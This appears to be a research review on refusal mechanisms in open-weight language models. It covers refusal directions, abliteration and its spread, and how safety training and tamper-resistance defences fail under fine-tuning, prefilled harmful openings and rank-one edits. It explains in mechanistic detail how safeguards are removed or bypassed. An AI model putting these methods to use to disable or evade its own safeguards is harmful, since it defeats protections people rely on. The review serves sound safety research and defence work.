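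Removing the new directions did less damage than removing the difference-in-means directions. On TruthfulQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 52.8 unaltered, 48.7 without the difference-in-means direction, and 51.0 without the new one. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average with the new directions. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to include information unrelated to refusal, and removing that information makes the model somewhat less accurate.

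They went on to search for whole regions of directions. A cone, in their sense, consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane that contains no negative numbers, so (0.6, 0.8) belongs to it and (0.6, −0.8) does not. Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, in which the sampled directions control refusal. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models, so five is not a sharp measurement of how many dimensions refusal occupies.

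Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. When the researchers removed one direction, a second one at right angles to it became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute new activations from everything they receive. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition. Each was weaker than the last, but on the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, removing four or more together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

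This is good evidence that the 2024 direction is not the only one that can control refusal. It is weaker evidence that models normally refuse through several separate mechanisms, because a gradient search finds vectors that produce a given effect whether or not the model ordinarily uses them. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions on the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. To check that ordinary text can affect the new directions, they trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of them. The suffixes suppressed it and got the model to comply 36% of the time.

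It is still surprising that refusals of requests as different as fraud and bomb-making depend on so few directions. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to the way refusals begin. During training, the loss on the first token of a refusal has the gradient

g = −wᵣ + Wp

Here wᵣ is the output vector of that token, and Wp is the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities p. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, wᵣ is the same for every example, and training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in much the same direction.

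Labunets measures the spread of a set of vectors by its stable rank, which is 1 if they all lie along one line and larger if they point in many directions. For the first tokens alone, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 when every refusal opens the same way and 4 when four openings are equally common. In experiments on OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion weights, more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction suppressed refusal less when the openings were more varied. Labunets did not test Llama, but in the published examples from the 2023 project, Llama 2-Chat refused requests about pies, smoothies, quilts and websites with the same opening sentence, which is the pattern the explanation requires.

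### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, using the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and Qwen2.

At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer were close to other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and those same harmful requests were close to harmless ones that the model answered. The template tokens apparently help produce the refusal, since leaving them out lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests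 from 96.0% to 58.9%.

Zhao and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. On Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, compared with 0.57 between the activations of refused requests and the refusal direction. Either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the best refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

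To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, the researchers used a task in which judging a request harmful leads to agreement instead of refusal. They appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

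The first result is strong evidence, since a vector that merely encouraged refusal would not be expected to produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret because "No" resembles a refusal, so the refusal direction might favour that word regardless of how the model judges the request. The test therefore supports the conclusion that the refusal direction acts mainly on the form of the answer, but it does not rule out some effect on the judgement.

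The distinction between harmfulness and refusal helps explain why Zou and colleagues could still read harmfulness in Vicuna's activations after an adversarial suffix had made the model comply. Zhao and colleagues found that such suffixes, and prompts that embed a request in an elaborate template, mostly suppress the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal sometimes stays high. Persuasive rewording instead lowered the harmfulness signal itself in some cases, so the activations looked like those of a harmless request.

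Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples. The models began to answer harmful requests they had not been trained on, yet the harmfulness signal for these requests hardly changed. The kind of fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues had used in 2023 may therefore leave a model's ability to recognise harmful requests largely intact and change only how it responds to them. Zhao and colleagues also found little change in the refusal representation, which is puzzling if that representation determines whether the model refuses. They left the effects of fine-tuning on activations to future research.

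### Refusals for other reasons

Models also decline harmless requests, which may be because they lack a capability or the user left out something essential. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete questions, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, one of them Llama 3.

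Most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content rules were more similar to each other than to those for missing capabilities or missing information.

Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The test set contained 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unaltered model got half of each group wrong. On Llama 3, the direction for hate speech raised the refusal rate to 100% in both groups. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person raised it to 88% for requests the model should refuse and 85% for those it should answer. Overall accuracy stayed near 50% in nearly every case, because steering made the model refuse more requests of both kinds without making it better at telling them apart.

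The wording varied with the direction. One made the models stress that they are not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to moral judgements or warnings about illegality.

Removing the directions gave less uniform results. Removing a direction derived from safety refusals suppressed those refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. On a pool of requests from all 11 categories, removing any single category's direction from Llama 3 turned 14.1% to 39.1% of its refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories turned 69.5%. The gap was wider on Gemma 2, at most 14.1% for a single category and 81.1% for the mixture.

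Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to ignorance with refusals on safety grounds, using tighter controls. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with each set sharing a topic and form. In each set, one prompt asks about something that does not exist, one asks for something sensitive, and the other two are answerable versions of these. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. That is higher than most of the values Joad and colleagues found, perhaps because the matched prompts removed differences of topic.

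Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two, but this follows arithmetically from the cosines and adds no new evidence. Testing whether a classifier trained on one kind of refusal works on the other is a better check. Classifiers trained on safety refusals recognised refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues propose that earlier layers commit the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason.

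Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusal directions are approximately parallel across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that the Belarusian direction is approximately parallel to the English one, but does not find this for Bashkir, Tajik or Yoruba. The Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to the English one at the layer used for the comparison. However, the Bashkir signal was strongest in later layers, so some of the difference may come from where in the network refusal appears.

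### How distinct directions can act like one control

A small example shows how directions with a cosine of 0.5 or less can have nearly the same effect when added but quite different effects when removed. Suppose the first number of an activation determines whether the model refuses, and the second determines the style of the refusal. Two kinds of refusal have the directions a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so they are far from parallel.

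Adding 5 units of a changes an activation by (4, 3), and adding 5 units of b changes it by (4, −3). In both cases the first number rises by 4 and the model refuses, but the style of the refusal differs.

Now take a refusal of the first kind, with activation (4, 3), and remove b. The component along b is 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = 1.4, and subtracting 1.4b leaves (2.88, 3.84). The first number has fallen only from 4 to 2.88, which may still be enough for the model to refuse. Removing a instead leaves (0, 0). Adding a vector can cause a refusal even if it overlaps only slightly with the shared part, because a large enough multiple makes up for the small overlap. Projecting a vector out prevents a refusal only if it removes most of the shared part, and the strength of a projection can't be increased.

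Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that was active in refusals of all 11 categories, and many other features that were specific to particular topics or styles. Each category's refusal direction therefore combines the core with a different set of specific features. Averaging the directions over all the categories would keep the core and lose much of what is specific to each, which fits the finding that the averaged direction worked best for removing refusal.

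Directions that hardly overlap can also have similar effects, so overlap is not the whole explanation. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) studies a direction for a compliant persona, which suppresses refusal. Its cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, but would be close to −1 if it worked by cancelling that direction. Adding 10 units of the persona vector to Llama's activations directly lowers the component along the refusal direction by only 1.8. The rest of the effect must arise in later layers, which turn the change of persona into a change in refusal. Similarly, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports two directions, 81 degrees apart, that turn wrong answers into refusals with indistinguishable results. If separate directions feed into the same later computation, someone who only counts refusals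 could not distinguish them from a single control.

### When the question asks for a letter

The refusal direction also depends on how a question is asked. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 each question twice, once with the options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and once as an open question. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they refused the open version most of the time.

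In Llama 3.1, the activations for open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions included multiple-choice options, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The instruction to answer with a letter accounted for most of the difference. Adding it lowered the probability of a refusal-like opening from about 0.5 to about 0.05.

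The researchers suspected that choosing a letter competes with refusing, so they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is causal evidence for some competition, but a rise to 0.05 leaves most of the missing refusals unexplained. On Qwen3, refusal did not return, and the difference in cosines was also weak.

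Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores on hazardous topics mainly measure a model's knowledge and give little indication of whether it would refuse. This may also explain why the refusal vector of Panickssery and colleagues had so little effect in open-ended conversation. They derived it from activations at the answer letters of multiple-choice questions, where the usual refusal signal may have been largely absent.

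### What "mediated by a single direction" can now mean

Read strictly, "mediated" in the 2024 title means that a harmful request leads to a refusal through a single direction, which is hard to reconcile with the later findings. But Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof, and a more modest claim has held up well. For many chat models, when users make openly harmful requests in English and in the ordinary chat format, there is at least one direction whose removal prevents most refusals and whose addition causes them. Llama 2-Chat with its default system prompt remains an exception. In this more modest claim, "single" means that a researcher can control refusal by changing one direction, not that the model uses only one feature or mechanism.

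Which version is true matters less for the security of open weights than for monitoring a model from inside. Somebody who wants to disable a model's refusals needs only one direction that works, whether or not others exist. But a detector that reads the refusal direction would miss an adversarial prompt that suppresses it, while a detector that reads harmfulness might still respond to the prompt.

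Zhao and colleagues built such a detector from the harmfulness signal and compared it with Llama Guard 3. Their detector flagged 65.0% of the persuasive prompts that had got Llama 3 to comply, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.8%. It did worse than Llama Guard 3 on some other tests, including one on template-based prompts that had got Qwen2 to comply, where it flagged 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 91.4%.

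## 2024 to 2026: abliteration and its measured effects

Arditi and colleagues showed that editing a model's weights once can permanently remove the refusal direction. Hobbyists adopted this edit within weeks and named it abliteration. Abliterated chat models refuse much less, and people can download and use them without having to train anything or understand activations.

### From Llama 3 to thousands of models

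A blog post previewed the finding in the spring of 2024, around the time Meta released Llama 3. A developer who posts as failspy applied it first to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, in a version that Featherless' *failspy/kappa-3-phi-abliterated* (2024) dates to May 6. failspy then released an edited version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. In *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, failspy warned that the model might still refuse or lecture users, admitted to little testing, and asked people to report any "quirks" they noticed.

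The name "abliteration" combines "ablate" and "obliterated". According to Featherless' *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-v3.5* (2024), it was meant to distinguish the edited models from the "uncensored" models that hobbyists had made by fine-tuning. An article by Maxime Labonne popularized the name later in 2024.

Estimates of how many such models exist depend on what people count. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The most detailed count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers every way of removing safety training, including fine-tuning. It found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 copies that others had compressed to run on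 ordinary computers.

These figures are rough. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results and did not measure its error rate. For about a fifth of the originals, the published information did not indicate the technique. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models by about March 2025, nearly as many as 10a Labs found a year later, so the two must have used different criteria. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of abliterated models alone.

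The growth in uncensored models is much clearer than their total number. Until late 2025, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. After the release of a free program that automates abliteration, the rate rose to about 338 a month. By early 2026, the program accounted for 54% of new originals.

Llama was the most common starting point in the earlier study. Over the whole period 10a Labs covered, Llama and Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, each accounted for roughly 30% of the uncensored models.

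Taking down a model has little effect once others have copied it. Other people made about 1,800 repackaged copies of one account's 192 original models. Another account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but the models remained available elsewhere. Meta had the same problem after LLaMA leaked in 2023.

### Side effects on a task without refusals

Arditi and colleagues had found that scores on general tests such as MMLU hardly changed after the edit. Those tests measure whether a model can find the right answer, but they provide little information about how it behaves when there is no clear right answer. Fafuła (2026) set out to measure that behavior in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*.

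In this experiment, Fafuła compared two unedited models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with an abliterated version of each. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether the share price would go up or down. It also stated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote one sentence against its own decision. The experiment covered 60 companies and 18 weeks, and every model made each prediction five times, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model.

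The unedited models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so an edit that removed refusals and changed nothing else should have left the predictions the same, apart from chance. If the original model had refused to make predictions about the riskiest companies while the edited model answered every time, the two averages would have covered different companies and might have differed for that reason alone.

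The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The market rose over the period, but both versions of each model received the same evidence, and the edited versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. Greater skill probably does not explain the difference, because weekly share movements are close to random and none of the models could predict them.

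Qwen's average confidence rose by 0.109 after the edit, while Gemma's fell by 0.008. Fafuła takes this as evidence against the idea that abliterated models simply speak more freely, since that should have made both more confident. Gemma's drop is very small, which weakens the argument. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. At the threshold set in advance, there was almost no effect in either family.

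The increase in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła had predicted it before collecting the data, and it appeared in both families and in 16 of the 18 weeks for each. Its cause is less certain. Both abliterated models came from the same account, which has not fully published its procedure. The experiment also did not include an edit of the same size in an unrelated direction, so it cannot show whether removing the refusal direction in particular makes a model more optimistic or whether many edits would. It used only one task, in Polish, with the model in one role.

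Fafuła also nearly published a false result. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions, so the first run compared models that had received different prompts. Fafuła found the error by checking the prompts token by token, then discarded the run and repeated it. Researchers who download edited models from strangers may be measuring errors like this one instead of the effects of the edit.

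### Whether newer models resist

The creator of a newer method for removing refusals has claimed that ordinary abliteration works easily on older models but increasingly fails on recent ones. If so, model developers' safety training might be becoming more robust. In November 2026, Young tested the claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. None of the models was a Llama model.

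Young edited all ten models with several methods that remove one or more refusal directions. Each method had the same number of attempts and the same limit on how much it could change answers to harmless prompts. A judge model then counted refusals on 972 harmful requests. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The last column averages the direction-based methods.

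| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 (32 billion weights) | +0.8 | +36.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Qwen3.5 (4 billion) | +16.4 | +17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) and Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion) | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| Mistral Small, September 2024 and version 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 |

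Four of the five newer models kept more of their refusals, but this supports the claim less than it first seems to, because three of the newer models already refused much more than their predecessors before editing. The newer Mistral refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor, and the edits removed that entire difference. In the two Qwen pairs, the gap was about the same after editing as before, so the edits removed roughly as much refusal from the newer model as from the older one.

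The Gemma result depends on the choice of requests. The newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on the 200 requests for malicious code that Young collected, but 6.8 points less on the other 772, which came from public test sets.

Chance also affects the results substantially. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the refusal rate of every edited model changed, typically by about 9 points and once by 25. Among the differences between older and newer models, only the OLMo increase exceeded both of Young's estimates of this noise.

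OLMo is therefore the one good example of a newer model that resists abliteration, and it resisted only direction-based methods. Young also tried the newer method, which adjusts the weights without first estimating a refusal direction. Afterward, the older OLMo refused 13.3% of the requests and the newer one refused 10.8%. Labunets had found in a small OLMo 2 model that removing one direction works less well when the refusals in the training data begin in more varied ways. The same might be true of Olmo 3.1, but Young did not test this.

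With the newer method, the newer model in each of the five pairs refused between 26 points less and 34 points more than the older one. These figures are less reliable because each of the larger models had only one run.

Testing direction-based methods only on OLMo would have suggested that newer models are much harder to abliterate, while testing only Mistral would have suggested the opposite. The failure of one kind of edit is therefore weak evidence that a model is resistant. People working without Young's limits can also get better results. A version of Olmo 3.1 published by someone else refused only 0.7% of the requests, and one of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit of Qwen3.8. Neither version lost more than a point of general ability on average.

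### Legitimate uses and misuse

Many people who want a model that does not refuse have no harmful purpose. Users complain that chat models turn down innocent requests, as Llama 2-Chat did with recipes that sounded dangerous. Abliteration reduces these refusals. In Young's main comparison, 41 of the 42 edited models refused significantly fewer of 350 harmless requests than the originals did. The loss in general ability was usually small, with average changes across five benchmarks ranging from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, but one modified edit that removed more of Gemma 4's refusals lowered its average score by 21.4 points.

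Researchers also have reasons to use abliterated models. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, names cognitive modelling, adversarial testing and security analysis as legitimate work that refusals hinder. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher quoted by Michigan Public, suggests that police could use such models to simulate possible attacks. The small changes in benchmark scores are reassuring for researchers measuring a model's capabilities. Researchers studying how the original model would judge or decide something have more reason for caution, because Fafuła's edited models made different decisions from the originals on a task unrelated to refusal.

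There is little evidence of misuse, partly because these models run on private computers where nobody can observe them. Michigan Public reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack with explosives, and that a user on a cybercrime forum recommended abliteration to another who wanted to make scam calls. Neither story shows that a model gave useful help.

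10a Labs found 1,643 public programs built on uncensored models and classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve good or bad ends. These counts are better evidence of intent than of harm, since a published program may not work or have any users. They also cover all uncensored models, including many that people made by fine-tuning.

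In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. But an answer can comply with a request without being useful, as the fine-tuning studies of 2023 had already shown.

Hunter worries less about the information abliterated models provide than about the encouragement they give. In demonstrations, some cheerfully approved of a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Fafuła allows that the extra optimism about share prices may be part of a broader shift towards positivity or agreeableness. If so, the edit may change how a model responds to a dangerous plan as well as whether it refuses to help.

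Fine-tuning could already remove refusals cheaply, so abliteration adds to the risk of misuse mainly by reducing the skill required. Lermen and colleagues withheld their altered model in 2023, but thousands of edited models are now public. Developers have had limited success in making refusals persist after later changes to the weights.

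## 2024 to 2026: why safety training is fragile and attempts to make it last

Two studies from 2024 used Llama 2-Chat to find out why refusals are easy to remove. One searched the weights and concluded that refusals depend on a small part of the network. The other compared the chat model with its base model token by token and concluded that safety training mostly changes how answers begin. Meanwhile, other researchers tried to build safeguards that would survive changes to the weights.

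### A small part of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the aim was to find weights that matter for refusing harmful requests and for little else. For each weight w, the researchers estimated how much the loss on a set of answers would change if they set w to zero:

importance(w) = |w × gradient of the loss with respect to w|

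Multiplying a weight of 0.02 by its gradient of 5 gives an importance of 0.1. The researchers calculated importance separately for refusals of 420 harmful requests and for ordinary answers from a cleaned version of the Alpaca data. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

Crossing out the overlap was essential. When Wei and colleagues skipped this step and deleted the weights most important for refusals, the 7-billion-weight model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score roughly 0.37, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer about four. When they crossed out the overlap, deleting less than 3% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests, and its accuracy stayed above 0.5. They describe this loss as mild, though a drop to 0.5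 would erase more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

A second version of the experiment, which removed rank-one pieces of the weight matrices, gave a cleaner result. Any weight matrix is a sum of such pieces, each with the same form as the smallest possible LoRA update, and the matrices here have up to 4,096 of them. Removing fewer than 100 disabled most refusals. In one case, the altered model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and over 90% under two kinds of attack, while its accuracy stayed at 0.58. This fits the later finding of Arditi and colleagues, since abliteration also makes a rank-one change to each matrix it edits.

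If refusals depend on so few weights, freezing those weights during fine-tuning might preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning on small numbers of Alpaca examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
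| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights, starting with those most important for refusals, made little difference once fine-tuning used 50 examples. Fine-tuning can apparently bypass the original refusal mechanism without damaging it. The small number of critical weights therefore explains why deleting those weights weakens refusals, but not why fine-tuning also weakens them.

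These rates are hard to reconcile with Guan and colleagues' later finding that 100 random Alpaca examples did no measurable damage to the same model. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which probably explains some of the difference, and the training settings may explain more. They also tested only Llama 2-Chat, because few other public models had gone through such thorough safety training.

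### The first few tokens

Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 study of fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, proposed a different explanation with another team in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). They found that the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when they forced it to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

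The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining do not go on to give instructions. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making such openings likely. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(rest of the answer | first token)

Suppose safety training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The model will almost never give the harmful answer on its own, but anyone who can supply the first token will get the rest nine times out of ten.

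To see whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the 330 requests and compared the chat and base models' predictions at every token. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero where two models assign the same probabilities:

D = Σ p_chat × log(p_chat / p_base)

The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Consistent with this, the chat model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

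Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the first tokens most, because the chat model had given them very low probabilities, which made their gradients large. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The researchers then tried to make the safety training deeper. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 256 artificial examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own original answers to keep its other behaviour the same. Afterwards, starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens led to a harmful answer in only 2.8% of cases, and starting it with 40 did so in 4.5%. The model lost little of its usefulness.

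But fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed refusals from the model with deeper safety training, although it worked less well in several cases. If fine-tuning succeeded only because safety training was shallow, that model should have resisted much better. Shallowness explains why forcing the first words of an answer works, and probably why fine-tuning works so fast, but it can't be the only reason fine-tuning works.

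A second repair changed the fine-tuning itself. The researchers multiplied the gradient at each token by

weight = 2σ(β × (log p_chat − log p_new))

Here p_chat is the token's probability under the original chat model, p_new is its probability at the current point in fine-tuning, and σ is the sigmoid function, which Meta also used to train its reward models. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as p_new rises above p_chat. If a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.1, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 2, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.89 with β = 0.1, the value used from the sixth token on. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers in 4.6% of cases with this method and 88.9% without it. After fine-tuning on summarising conversations, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good with the method as without it.

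A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers could use this method, but it does not protect weights that people have downloaded.

Later work supports the idea that depth can vary. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on safety examples in a staged order suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly over the whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took the template tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn and inserted them partway through harmful answers. A linear probe on these tokens identified the harm more clearly as the answers grew longer. As in Zhao and colleagues' work on separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the model seems to represent harm internally without acting on it.

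### Training against simulated tampering

A safeguard for open weights can try to remove either a model's willingness to help with something harmful, as ordinary safety training does, or the knowledge it would need. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to protect both kinds of safeguard with one method, tampering attack resistance (TAR).

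TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the program makes a copy, fine-tunes it on harmful material for up to 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how dangerous the copy has become. It then updates the original so that the next attack will achieve less. In simplified notation, it minimises

loss = λ₁ × danger(model after attack) + λ₂ × damage(model before attack)

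The second term keeps ordinary answers and activations close to what they were. The defense depends heavily on how danger is defined. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. Training the attacked copy to spread its probabilities evenly over many tokens instead eventually disrupted the whole attack.

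They applied this to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and measured its knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice test on hazardous subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning variations.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | RMU after attack |
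|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR also lowered scores on other academic subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It appeared to be good at hiding knowledge but much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama 3. TAR also reduced the model's score on a test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

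### Disrupting harmful representations

Andy Zou, the lead author of *Representation Engineering*, and a number of other researchers introduced circuit breakers in 2024. These change how the model processes harmful content instead of teaching it to say no. A LoRA adapter learns to keep the activations on harmless text as they were, and to turn the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones:

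cos(h_new, h_old) ≈ 0

Later layers then receive activations they cannot use, and the output becomes incoherent. This can work even if an attacker has forced the model to begin its reply by agreeing, because it does not depend on the opening words. A related method, representation noising (RepNoise), pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise.

Both methods were meant to make a model unable, not just unwilling, to use its harmful knowledge. But the adapter and the noise only disrupt the model's access to that knowledge, and further training may restore that access. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, harmful prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breakers after fine-tuning, which is worse than the 72.5% for the ordinary model. With RepNoise, the rate was 74.5%, but this figure comes from a Llama 2 model, so it is not directly comparable.

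### Repeating the attacks with small changes

The strongest evidence against these defences came from Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and Google. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they mostly repeated the original tests of TAR and RepNoise, using the defended models that the developers had released.

RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always used the examples in the same order. The Princeton and Google team shuffled them, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs produced a model about as harmful as Llama 2-Chat with no defence.

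For TAR, they ran three of the original paper's attacks five times each. That paper had reported that two failed completely and one partly succeeded. In the new tests, the best run of each attack raised the score on hazardous biology above 60%, close to the original Llama 3's score. Ordinary changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. TAR seemed to work partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, so it was much weaker against more stable attacks.

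An average over many attacks is also misleading, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. Of the 28 attacks in the first version of the TAR paper, 20 used the same data with different settings. That version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the later version claims hundreds.

The team's most important finding was that the defences had made harmful knowledge harder to reach without removing it. They reasoned that training a model on other material cannot bring back information it has really lost. But fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text that it was supposed to remember restored most of its score on hazardous biology. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions. An early TAR model's score on the hazardous biology questions rose from about 25% to over 45% without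 further training when the researchers changed the prompt format and took its choices from its full written answers instead of from the probabilities of the four answer letters.

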